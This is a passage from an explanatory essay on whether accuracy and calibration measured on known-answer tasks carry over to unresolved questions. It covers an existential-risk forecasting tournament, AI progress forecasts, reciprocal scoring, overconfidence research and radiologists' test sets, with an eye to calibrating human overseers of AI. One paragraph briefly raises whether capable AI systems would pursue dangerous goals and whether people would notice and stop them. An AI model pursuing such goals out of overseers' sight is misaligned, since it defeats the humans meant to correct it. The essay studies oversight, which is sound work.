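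People who need estimates of existential risk use the tournament's forecasts even though they cannot be scored yet. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of scientific progress against its dangers, calls them probably the best estimates in existence, partly because of the participants' forecasting records. This reasoning treats accuracy on short-run questions as a reason to trust long-run forecasts.

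### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the participants did.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The superforecasters' skill at forecasting politics seems to have carried over to these subjects well enough to match the specialists, but not to beat them. This weakens the case for favouring the superforecasters' 1% over the experts' 6% on the grounds that superforecasters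 are generally more accurate.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Questions about unlikely events are a poor way to tell whether 1% or 6% is the better forecast. If the event doesn't happen, the two forecasts get Brier scores of 0.0002 and 0.0072, and a single bad answer on another question would outweigh the difference. Even if none of 50 independent events of this kind happens, the evidence favours the 1% forecaster by only about 13 to 1.

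The institute then compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### What a near-zero correlation can show

The short-run scores therefore don't favour either side. Keeping only the most accurate quarter of participants would have produced roughly the same estimates of long-run risk as keeping everybody.

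Nobody knows the outcome of the long-run questions, so the institute could only correlate accuracy on short-run questions with opinions about long-run ones. The lack of a strong correlation does not show that accurate forecasters are wrong about the long run, or that their skill disappears over long periods. Even if the correlation had been strong, with the best short-run forecasters all giving low risk estimates, we would still have to assume that what made them accurate about 2024 also makes them accurate about 2100.

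A correlation between accuracy and estimated risk can also miss a real difference in skill, because it only shows whether accurate forecasters tend to give higher or lower estimates than the rest. Suppose the best estimate of some risk is 5%. If the accurate forecasters all say 5%, while half of the inaccurate ones say 1% and half say 9%, the correlation is zero even though the accurate forecasters gave better estimates. Comparing the median estimates of more and less accurate participants, as the institute also did, could miss this difference too.

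Noise could also easily have hidden a weak relationship between forecasting skill and risk estimates. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance, and accuracy on 38 questions is an imperfect measure of skill. Based on the consistency of scores in the Good Judgment Project, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.15 on a test of this length, so the study would have missed it about half the time. The chance of missing it was probably higher than that, because the participants resembled one another more than the project's volunteers did, and many of the questions depended on the same developments. The study would probably still have detected a strong relationship.

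The most serious difficulty is that participants who disagreed about the long run often agreed about the short run. When the organisers compared the participants most and least concerned about AI, they found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two camps make the same predictions for 2025, their scores will be the same whatever happens. Fixing this would take questions on which the camps expect different outcomes, not more participants.

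Some of the questions due in 2030 may be of that kind. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The 2030 answers will also provide a first check of how far ahead forecasting skill extends, by showing whether the people who did well over three years also do well over eight.

One reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that it also matters which accurate forecasters are chosen. Two strong performers in a public forecasting contest, the group Samotsvety and the prediction site Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and hand-picked.

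### Everyone underestimated AI

The tournament also revealed a shared bias. The institute examined the probabilities participants had given in 2022 to four AI results that had occurred by mid-2025. Three were scores on standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

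| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating these results as four separate surprises exaggerates the evidence, because faster progress in language models drove all of them. The superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of all four happening if they were independent, but as high as 1 in 43 if they were bound to happen together. For the experts, the range is 1 in 500 to about 1 in 12. Both groups did badly and the superforecasters did worse, but it is hard to say by how much.

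Later forecasts erred in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, AI experts had done somewhat better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, which the companies had passed by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

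Todd also underestimated AI progress, although he was more bullish than most. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so they are not a systematic sample, but his article's main finding agrees with the tournament's.

There is a good argument for raising these forecasters' estimates of AI risk somewhat, though it doesn't follow that the estimates must be too low. An estimate of AI risk depends partly on how soon AI becomes very capable, and the forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 20% chance of AI powerful enough to threaten humanity this century, and a 2% chance that such an AI would cause extinction. That makes the risk 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' actual median of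 0.38% for extinction from AI. If recent progress persuades the forecaster to raise the 20% to 80% without changing the 2%, the risk rises to 1.6%.

In the same example, even certainty that powerful AI is coming can't raise the forecaster's estimate above 2%. The rest of the disagreement is over whether such systems would pursue dangerous goals and whether people would notice and stop them. Scores on mathematics tests provide very little evidence on either question. Benchmark errors therefore justify revising the parts of a risk estimate that depend on the speed of progress, but they don't provide a number by which to multiply the whole estimate.

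The direction of the forecasters' errors also changed with the subject, and they overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts had expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. This may help explain why the two groups were equally accurate overall. An organiser who concluded from the AI questions that these forecasters underestimate technological progress, and adjusted their climate forecasts to match, would have made those forecasts worse.

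The forecasters did not underestimate everything about AI. Todd notes that he and most others correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. In early 2025 he was unsure whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He reports that he had corrected this by the end of the year and that his later forecasts were more accurate. A correction factor calculated from his early forecasts would have pushed the later ones too high.

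### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

If a question won't be resolved for decades, an organiser can score forecasters against something available sooner. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), the plan behind the tournament, recommended reciprocal scoring. The organiser picks highly accurate forecasters and assigns them at random to separate teams that can't communicate. Each team predicts the other team's median forecast and gets its score as soon as both have answered.

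The method is supposed to work because neither team can see what the other is thinking. If each team expects the other to look for the right answer, its best strategy is to do the same. This fails if the teams can collude or both expect a lazy answer such as 50%, so the organiser needs rules that make such shortcuts impractical.

Reciprocal scoring has experimental support on ordinary questions. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned forecasters to different scoring methods. Forecasters scored on predicting other forecasters' answers were as accurate about real events as those scored on the events themselves, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. But the researchers could only establish this for questions whose answers became known. Using reciprocal scoring for forecasts about the year 2100 assumes that it works equally well for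 them.

A simpler alternative, proxy scoring, measures how close each person's forecast is to the consensus of a crowd or of forecasters with good records. The Forecasting Proficiency Test scores its forecasting questions this way and predicts later accuracy fairly well. As long as the consensus is roughly right, people close to it will tend to be accurate.

Both methods fail when the consensus is wrong. Suppose an organiser in 2022 had scored people by their distance from the superforecasters' 2.3% for an Olympiad gold medal. Someone who said 2.3% would have received a perfect score, and someone who said 30% a poor one. But the gold medal was won, and the Brier scores for those forecasts were 1.91 and 0.98, so the 30% forecast was much closer to the truth. Prizes for agreement would also have discouraged people from sharing unusual but correct views. The 2022 plan acknowledges that two teams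 may agree because they share a misconception. It recommends trusting these scores only where they reduce noise or bias, or help predict things that can be checked.

This makes one of the tournament's findings hard to interpret. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. Better judges may see less danger, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. People often assume that others think as they do, so anyone with an unusual view will tend to predict the crowd badly, whether or not the view is right.

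### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Very few long-range forecasts are old enough to check. One exception is a set from Tetlock's earlier research on expert political judgment, in which he asked a few dozen people to forecast up to 25 years ahead. The last of those forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

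In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered similar questions and also estimated how likely various borders were to change or regions to secede. Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists in each subject with well-educated forecasters from outside that subject. They used a version of the Brier score that always gives a 50% forecast 0.25.

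| Subject and forecasters | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate than the other forecasters at both five and 25 years. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the others. Specialists in borders had no advantage at any point. So on these two subjects, the five-year scores correctly indicated whether the specialists would be more accurate over 25 years. The 2022 tournament was meant to find this kind of carry-over.

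The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because only three countries went nuclear, India and Pakistan (both in 1998) and North Korea (in 2006). The forecasts were cumulative, so a test in the first five years counts in all three columns. Only North Korea's test fell between 10 and 25 years after a forecast, and only for the 1988 group, which included four specialists. Most of the apparent skill at 25 years therefore reflects skill at 10 years or less, together with correct forecasts that other countries would not go nuclear. Tetlock and colleagues had also chosen slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid.

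The direction of errors varied here too. On average, forecasters overestimated the risk of proliferation by about 2 percentage points and underestimated the risk of border changes by about 2 points. Specialists and non-specialists erred in the same direction in each case.

In 1997, the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists gave lower probabilities than the others for the next 10 years (5% against 13%) and the next 25 (11% against 18%), and no such attack occurred. Their better record doesn't help in choosing between the two groups' longer-range forecasts, because those were nearly the same, at about 30% for 2047 and 40% for 2097.

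A single event could also have reversed that record. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear attack had occurred between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 on these questions and the others 0.73. For extreme risks they recommend a logarithmic score, which penalizes people much more heavily than the Brier score does for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. If an event occurs, forecasts of 1% and 6% get similar Brier scores on this scale, 0.98 and 0.88, but logarithmic scores of 4.6 and 2.8. The heavier penalty for dismissing a catastrophe still applies only if the catastrophe happens.

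## Overconfidence measured in one subject and tested in another

The forecasting tournaments left open whether a person's overconfidence in one subject carries over to another. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s by testing the same people in two or more subjects, asking how sure they are of each answer, and checking their confidence against the known answers.

### What a confidence score measures

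Most of these studies measure overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of right answers, as Himmelstein and colleagues did with their current-affairs quiz. A negative difference means underconfidence. Moore and Healy call this kind of overconfidence overestimation, to distinguish it from other kinds, such as believing that you are better than other people.

The gap doesn't measure how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, which is called resolution. Suppose two people each answer 100 two-choice questions and get 58 right. Both say they are 90% sure of 40 answers and 60% sure of the other 60, an average of 72%, so both are overconfident by 14 points. The first person is right on 30 of the 40 confident answers and 28 of the 60 doubtful ones, so it makes sense to rely on the confident answers and check the rest. The second is right on 23 of the 40 and 35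 of the 60, so this person's confidence doesn't help decide which answers to check.

Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, measured resolution with the gamma correlation, which pairs each of a person's right answers with each of their wrong ones. Among pairs without tied confidence, gamma is the share in which the person was more confident in the right answer, minus the share in which they were more confident in the wrong one. It is 0.55 for the first person in the example and −0.02 for the second.

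### The hard–easy effect

Suppose the first person also takes an easier test and states about the same confidence.

| Test | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 76% | 85% | −9 points |
| Hard | 72% | 58% | +14 points |

Someone who saw only the easy test would conclude that this person is underconfident and add 9 points to their confidence. On the hard test, that correction would raise 72% to 81%, which is 23 points too high instead of 14.

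This pattern is the hard–easy effect. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people were overconfident on sets of two-choice questions where they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Many psychologists took this as evidence about how people think. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that much of the effect is a statistical artefact, for three reasons.

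- **The ends of the scale.** Confidence on a two-choice question runs from 50% to 100%. Someone who gets everything right can't be overconfident, and someone who gets half right can't be underconfident. Any random error in choosing a number near either end can only push it towards the middle.
- **Counting accuracy twice.** Accuracy determines both how hard a test looks and how large the gap is. If people are 75% confident and would get 75% right in the long run, those who happen to get 70% on one test will look overconfident, and those who get 80% will look underconfident.
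- **Regression.** Confidence and accuracy are imperfectly correlated, so where accuracy is unusually low, confidence tends to be closer to average.

Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 of their own data sets for the first two problems. Before the corrections, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. Afterwards it rose by only 2 points, and the margin of error included zero.

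Overconfidence also depends on how researchers choose the questions. Test writers like surprising facts, so they tend to include too many questions on which a normally useful clue gives the wrong answer. For example, someone who knows that capitals are usually large cities may pick Sydney over Canberra as Australia's capital. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 data sets that used hand-picked questions with 35 that used questions drawn at random from a defined set, such as all German cities above a certain size. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but people got 64% of the hand-picked questions right and 72% of the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point respectively. Difficulty explained only part of this difference. Among hard sets with the same accuracy, 65%, overconfidence was 10 points for hand-picked questions and 5 for random ones.

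The artefact argument is a convincing criticism of psychological theories, but it is less reassuring to anyone who has to use the numbers. Luck in the accuracy score averages out over a long test, but errors near the ends of the scale don't. If a judge's "100% sure" answers are right only 93% of the time, the reason hardly matters to someone relying on them. The finding about question choice matters more for known-answer tasks, because an organiser who collects tricky test items will probably overestimate how overconfident people are on routine work.

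### The same people in different subjects

In *The Domain Specificity and Generality of Overconfidence*, West and Stanovich (1997) had 123 students answer knowledge questions and play a motor-skill game, predicting their performance before each round. The students were overconfident on both, but a student's overconfidence was to a considerable degree specific to the task. Still, students who kept predicting too high in the game, even after seeing their results, were also more overconfident on the knowledge questions.

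Bornstein and Zickafoose tested whether a general-knowledge quiz could show how far to trust an eyewitness. In their first experiment, 117 psychology students took a 46-question quiz. Two to seven days later, they answered 46 questions about two people who had spoken to their class, including the colour of a speaker's shirt. The second experiment used 96 students and a film clip.

Jonsson and Allwood (2003), in *Stability and variability in the realism of confidence judgments over time*, gave 79 Swedish high-school students a vocabulary test and a test of logical and spatial problems. The students took a new version of each test on three occasions, two weeks apart.

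Later studies used larger samples. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues, 2020) tested 181 young adults on memory for word pairs, general knowledge, comparing numbers of dots, and manipulating letters and digits in their heads. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* (Benwell, Mohr and colleagues, 2022) asked 473 people to judge which of two boxes held more dots and which of two countries had the larger population.

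These two studies measured resolution with the ratio meta-d′/d′ instead of gamma, because gamma tends to be higher when the questions are easier. In this ratio, d′ measures how well a person picks the right option, and meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the person's confidence ratings if those ratings used all the information behind the answers. A ratio of 1 means no information was lost between answering and rating. The average ratio in Benwell and colleagues' study was 0.80 for dots and 1.07 for populations.

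The table shows how strongly people's scores in one subject correlated with their scores in another.

| Subjects compared | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and a live event (117 people) | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| General knowledge and a film clip (96) | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Vocabulary and logical/spatial problems (79) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
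| Four tasks, in pairs (181) | 0.19 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.25 | – | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Dots and country populations (473) | 0.52 | 0.26 | – | 0.09 |

Confidence carried over more strongly than accuracy in every study, though the difference was small in the Swedish one. *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* also reports correlated confidence biases across ten tasks in Denmark and Poland. Benwell and colleagues found a possible reason why confidence carries over. People with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident on both tasks but no less accurate. People with more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts were more confident on both tasks and less accurate.

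There is less evidence on the gap between confidence and accuracy. Mazancieux and colleagues planned to measure it, but their confidence scale put a pure guess at 0%, even though guessing gets half of two-choice questions right. The 0.17 for the film clip is probably too low, because two thirds of those students were warned about overconfidence between the two tests.

The Swedish correlation of 0.66 is high given how noisy the scores were. Overconfidence on the logical/spatial test correlated at only 0.23 to 0.50 with overconfidence on the same test weeks later. Even with all three occasions combined, noise of that size would limit the correlation between the two subjects to about 0.7, by the usual formula. So nearly all of the lasting differences in overconfidence between these students seem to have carried over from one subject to the other. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because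 the students took both tests in the same session, and a good or bad day would have affected both.

But the size of the gap changed a lot. On vocabulary, the students averaged 46.9% confidence and got 48.6% right, so they were underconfident by 1.7 points. On the logical/spatial problems, they averaged 56.1% confidence and got 44.4% right, so they were overconfident by 11.7 points. The students stayed in roughly the same order from least to most overconfident, so personal bias, as defined earlier, carried over. But the shared bias changed, so almost everyone's correction had to move by a similar amount.

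Difficulty alone can't explain that change, because accuracy fell by only 4 points while confidence rose by 9. Jonsson and Allwood suggest that working through a problem in several steps gives people more reasons to believe their answer, whether or not it is right. They didn't test this, but it is a worrying possibility for anyone who checks long proofs or arguments. Benwell and colleagues' participants were also more confident but less accurate when judging populations than when judging dots. In Bornstein and Zickafoose's first experiment, accuracy was 24 points higher on the eyewitness questions than on the quiz, but overconfidence was slightly higher too, at 19 points compared with 16.

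In *Overconfidence*, Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) separated real effects from statistical ones and found that overconfidence varied with the subject but not with difficulty as such. People also showed little overconfidence on two-choice questions but a lot when they gave ranges, as Cooke's experts do. Even an organiser who knew how hard the target tasks were would therefore not know what correction to apply.

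Holding accuracy constant can isolate a person's habitual confidence. *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory* adjusted the difficulty of a visual task and a memory task until each person got about 71% right on both. People's confidence on the two tasks was still closely correlated. When everyone is equally accurate, the most confident person is also the most overconfident, so in this setting stable confidence means a stable gap between confidence and accuracy. But adjusting a target task this way requires knowing its answers.

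### Whether knowing when you are wrong is a general ability

Resolution is how well an overseer's confidence distinguishes their right verdicts from their wrong ones. It may matter more than the average gap between confidence and accuracy, because it helps an organiser decide which verdicts need a second look. The evidence that resolution carries over from one subject to another is mixed, and Rahnev (2025) describes the question as still "hotly debated".

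The size of the correlations depends heavily on how researchers handle noise. The correlations of 0.05 to 0.25 in the table compare individual scores from 40 questions per task. Mazancieux and colleagues also used a statistical model that estimates how strongly people's underlying abilities are related after allowing for the noise in short tests. Those correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.69, and five of the six were distinguishable from zero. The higher figures are evidence that a general ability exists, but the lower figures are more relevant to deciding whether to trust a particular judge, because an organiser has only that judge's noisy score.

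Other studies also disagree. *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* found a correlation of 0.40 (uncertainty range 0.20 to 0.60) between resolution in general knowledge and in recognition memory. *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition* also found that resolution in memory and perception tended to correlate, in adults of all ages. Benwell and colleagues' correlation of 0.09 is hard to dismiss because it comes from a larger sample and more questions per task than Mazancieux and colleagues used. However, Benwell and colleagues caution that resolution scores may be noisier than confidence scores.

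In *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025) tested whether metacognitive ability carries over between domains. Their study was preregistered, so they published their plan before collecting data. They tested people on vision, memory, nutrition and global economics while controlling how well people performed. Different domains shared up to 15% to 20% of the variation in metacognition, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.4.

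The lowest correlation was between nutrition and economics, even though the two tests had the same format and difficulty. Lund and colleagues suspect that people hold different beliefs about how much they know in each subject. If so, choosing test questions that resemble the target task doesn't guarantee that the results will carry over better, which complicates the advice Cooke's followers give about seed questions. But this is only one result, and it conflicts with the common-sense view that similar tasks draw on similar skills.

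### Training with feedback

If overconfidence can't be corrected from outside, perhaps people can learn to correct it themselves. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after every session. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern.

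Bornstein and Zickafoose tested a much lighter treatment in their film-clip experiment. Before answering questions about the film, some students read that they had been overconfident on the general-knowledge quiz. Others read that most people are overconfident, and a control group read neither message.

| Message | Average confidence about the film | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 17 points |
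| "Most people are overconfident" | 58% | 10 points |
| "You were overconfident" | 54% | 2 points |

Both messages lowered confidence, and the difference between them was too small to rule out chance. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing about a shared bias, which required no test of the individual. Neither message improved resolution, the students' ability to tell which of their memories were wrong. Lowering confidence helped because the film questions were hard, with about half the answers right. On questions where people are underconfident, the same warning would have made calibration worse.

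A more recent trial is somewhat encouraging. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, followed 153 business students who made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy. The study was exploratory and relied on matching similar students, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned its hour of training, but tested it only on the kind of forecasting it taught.

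Such lessons may spread so little because people revise their beliefs about their own ability separately for each subject. *Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs* (2025) found this pattern in 330 people tested on memory, vision, nutrition and socioeconomic facts, although their confidence was partly general. Someone who learns that they know less about nutrition than they thought may still believe that they understand economics.

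### Using a confidence score where nobody knows the answers

Bornstein and Zickafoose proposed giving witnesses a general-knowledge quiz, so that jurors could be more cautious about the confident claims of people who did badly on it. Calibrating an overseer of an AI system applies the same idea, and their data show how it might work. In the first experiment, students averaged 74% confidence about what they had seen. Subtracting the average overconfidence on the quiz, 16 points, gives 58%, close to the 55% they got right.

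The Swedish students show how it can fail. Subtracting their overconfidence on the logical/spatial problems from their confidence on vocabulary would have given 35%, but they got 49% right. Their uncorrected confidence, 47%, was only two points off. The organiser could not have told from the first test that one correction would work and the other would not.

Predictions for individuals are weaker still. A gap correlation of 0.34 explains 12% of the differences between witnesses, as Bornstein and Zickafoose acknowledge, and 0.17 explains 3%. Most participants in these studies were also young people answering questions themselves, and none were judging someone else's work, as an overseer does.

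Confidence is the most stable quantity, but it is also the one an organiser least needs to predict, because judges can state it on the target task. The organiser can't see their accuracy there, and accuracy usually carried over poorly from one subject to another. A confidence test is still useful for comparing judges with each other, which matters wherever confident people get more say, as when researchers weight debate judges' votes by confidence.

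Suppose Anna averages 85% confidence on known-answer tasks and Ben averages 70%, and both are right 70% of the time. If Anna then says 85% on a target task and Ben says 70%, an evaluator can reasonably treat them as about equally sure and give their votes equal weight, provided Anna isn't the better judge of the new subject. But the evaluator shouldn't conclude that each has a 70% chance of being right, because the target tasks may be harder. If both are right only half the time on those tasks, Anna is overconfident by 35 points and Ben by 20. The difference between them is still 15 points, but a correction based on the known-answer tasks would leave both 20 points too confident.

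## Radiologists on test sets and in the clinic

Radiologists who screen women for breast cancer do much the same job as an overseer. They look at a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and either clear the woman or recall her for more tests. Clearing a woman who has cancer is a false approval, and recalling a healthy woman is a false rejection.

Many of these radiologists also take tests made up of old mammograms with known diagnoses. In their everyday work, biopsies show whether their recalls were right, and cancers diagnosed over the next year or two reveal some of what they missed. Researchers can therefore compare the same people's errors on known-answer tasks and on the real job, which they could almost never do for Cooke's experts.

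### The same images in a test and in the clinic

In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists re-read mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. The set had an unusually high share of cancers. The radiologists were more accurate in the clinic than in the laboratory, and differed less from one another. A test like this would make radiologists look worse than they are, and weights based on it would exaggerate the differences between them.

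Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) report in *Screening Mammography* that the radiologists had software to help them spot cancers in the clinic but not in the laboratory, which may partly explain why they did worse in the laboratory. Soh and colleagues kept conditions more alike when they had ten expert readers in Australia each re-read 200 of their own past cases. These readers were somewhat more accurate in the test than in the clinic, the opposite of the earlier result. They also seemed to catch more cancers in the test, but that difference could have been chance.

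The choice of cases could explain much of this. Soh and colleagues aimed to give each reader ten cancers the reader had caught and ten the reader had missed, which fixed the clinical detection rate at about 50% before the test began. Other readers had caught all the missed cancers, so a second look was likely to find some of them. When five other people read one of these sets twice, they typically caught 70% of the cancers both times.

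The readers' test verdicts also matched their clinical verdicts only moderately. Soh and colleagues report agreement of 0.69 to 0.73 on Kendall's W, which is 0.5 when two sets of ratings are unrelated. A W of 0.73 corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.46. The five people who read the same set twice under identical conditions reached only 0.77, a correlation of about 0.54, so most of the disagreement between clinic and test probably came from the readers' ordinary inconsistency.

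### Test scores and screening records

The largest studies of whether people who do best on a test also do best at work use PERFORMS, a scheme in which readers in the UK's breast screening programme regularly judge sets of difficult mammograms.

In *The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography*, Chen, James and colleagues (2021) compared 536 readers' misses on the PERFORMS test with their misses in real screening over three years. Two people read every mammogram in the English programme, so the researchers could count the cancers that the first reader missed and the second caught. The correlation was 0.23, or 0.27 using only the readers' rankings. The researchers concluded that the test "accurately reflects" real performance, but that wording is too strong for a correlation that explains about 5% of the variance. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 37% of the worst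 quarter of readers on the test would also be in the worst quarter at work, compared with 25% if the test were useless.

The true relationship is probably stronger than the measured one, because the clinical record is noisy too. At about seven cancers per 1,000 women, someone who reads 4,500 mammograms in three years sees around 32 cancers. A miss rate of 20% based on 32 cancers has a margin of error of 14 percentage points. The record also leaves out cancers that both readers missed, so it can't reveal a shared bias.

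In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (2017), Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues tested 83 American radiologists and reviewed three smaller studies.

| Readers | What the researchers compared | Correlation between test and clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 536 (PERFORMS) | Cancers missed | 0.23 |
| 83 | Share of cancers caught | 0.15 |
| 83 | Share of healthy women cleared | 0.14 |
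| 39 (PERFORMS) | Several measures | 0.29 to 0.41 |
| 27 | Share of cancers caught | −0.18 |
| 27 | Share of healthy women cleared | 0.41 |
| 20 | Several measures | 0.30 to 0.57 |

The ranges for the groups of 39 and 20 cover only the measures that showed a significant relationship, so they are probably too high. A radiologist's test score seems to be only weakly related to how they rank at work.

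How well test results predict clinical performance may depend on the test's design. Miglioretti and colleagues used five sets of about 110 mammograms, some with 15 cancers and some with 30. The correlation between readers' cancer detection rates on the test and in the clinic was 0.46 for the sets with 15 harder-to-spot cancers and close to zero for the sets with 30. Harder items should separate readers better, as with gold questions. It is less clear why fewer cancers would help, because a detection rate measured on 15 cancers is less precise than one measured on 30. Those sets may have felt more like normal work, or the result may have been luck. The 0.46 comes from 36 readers and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.69.

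The radiologists also scored much lower on the tests, where they caught 69% of the cases that experts thought needed a recall, than in the clinic, where they caught 87% of cancers. But when Miglioretti and colleagues compared test and clinic verdicts on the same mammograms, using actual cancer as the standard for both, detection rates were about the same (between 72% and 83%). Harder images and a different standard therefore explain most of the drop.

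*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* reports a much higher correlation, but for a different quantity. Among 41 readers, detection rates on a test correlated at 0.69 with the change in their real detection rates around the time they started taking tests. Readers who cleared fewer healthy women on the test also tended to improve more, at a correlation of −0.53. This pattern would be expected if the readers who improved were the ones most willing to recall people.

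### When cancers are rare

Cancer is far more common in test sets than in real screening. About three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, while laboratory search tasks usually include a target in half of the trials.

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target that was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of them. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets, respectively.

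Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, compared how radiologists read the same mammograms in the clinic and in the laboratory. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, all under fictitious names, to a Boston hospital's normal screening work. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each added case went to one of 14 radiologists. A common worry with hidden test cases is that people will recognize them, but none of the radiologists reported doing so. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session.

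| | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the laboratory found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so a radiologist in the right frame of mind could see those seven. Chance could explain the difference in recalls between the clinic and the laboratory, but not the difference in misses.

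Besides the share of cancers, the two conditions differed in that the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything. They also say a cleaner experiment is impractical, because radiologists in the clinic would notice at once if half their patients had cancer, and a laboratory version with 1% cancers would need thousands of normal mammograms. For an organiser who wants to predict errors at work from a test, the size of the gap matters more than its cause, and the miss rate in the clinic was two and a half times the rate on the test.

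### Moving the threshold

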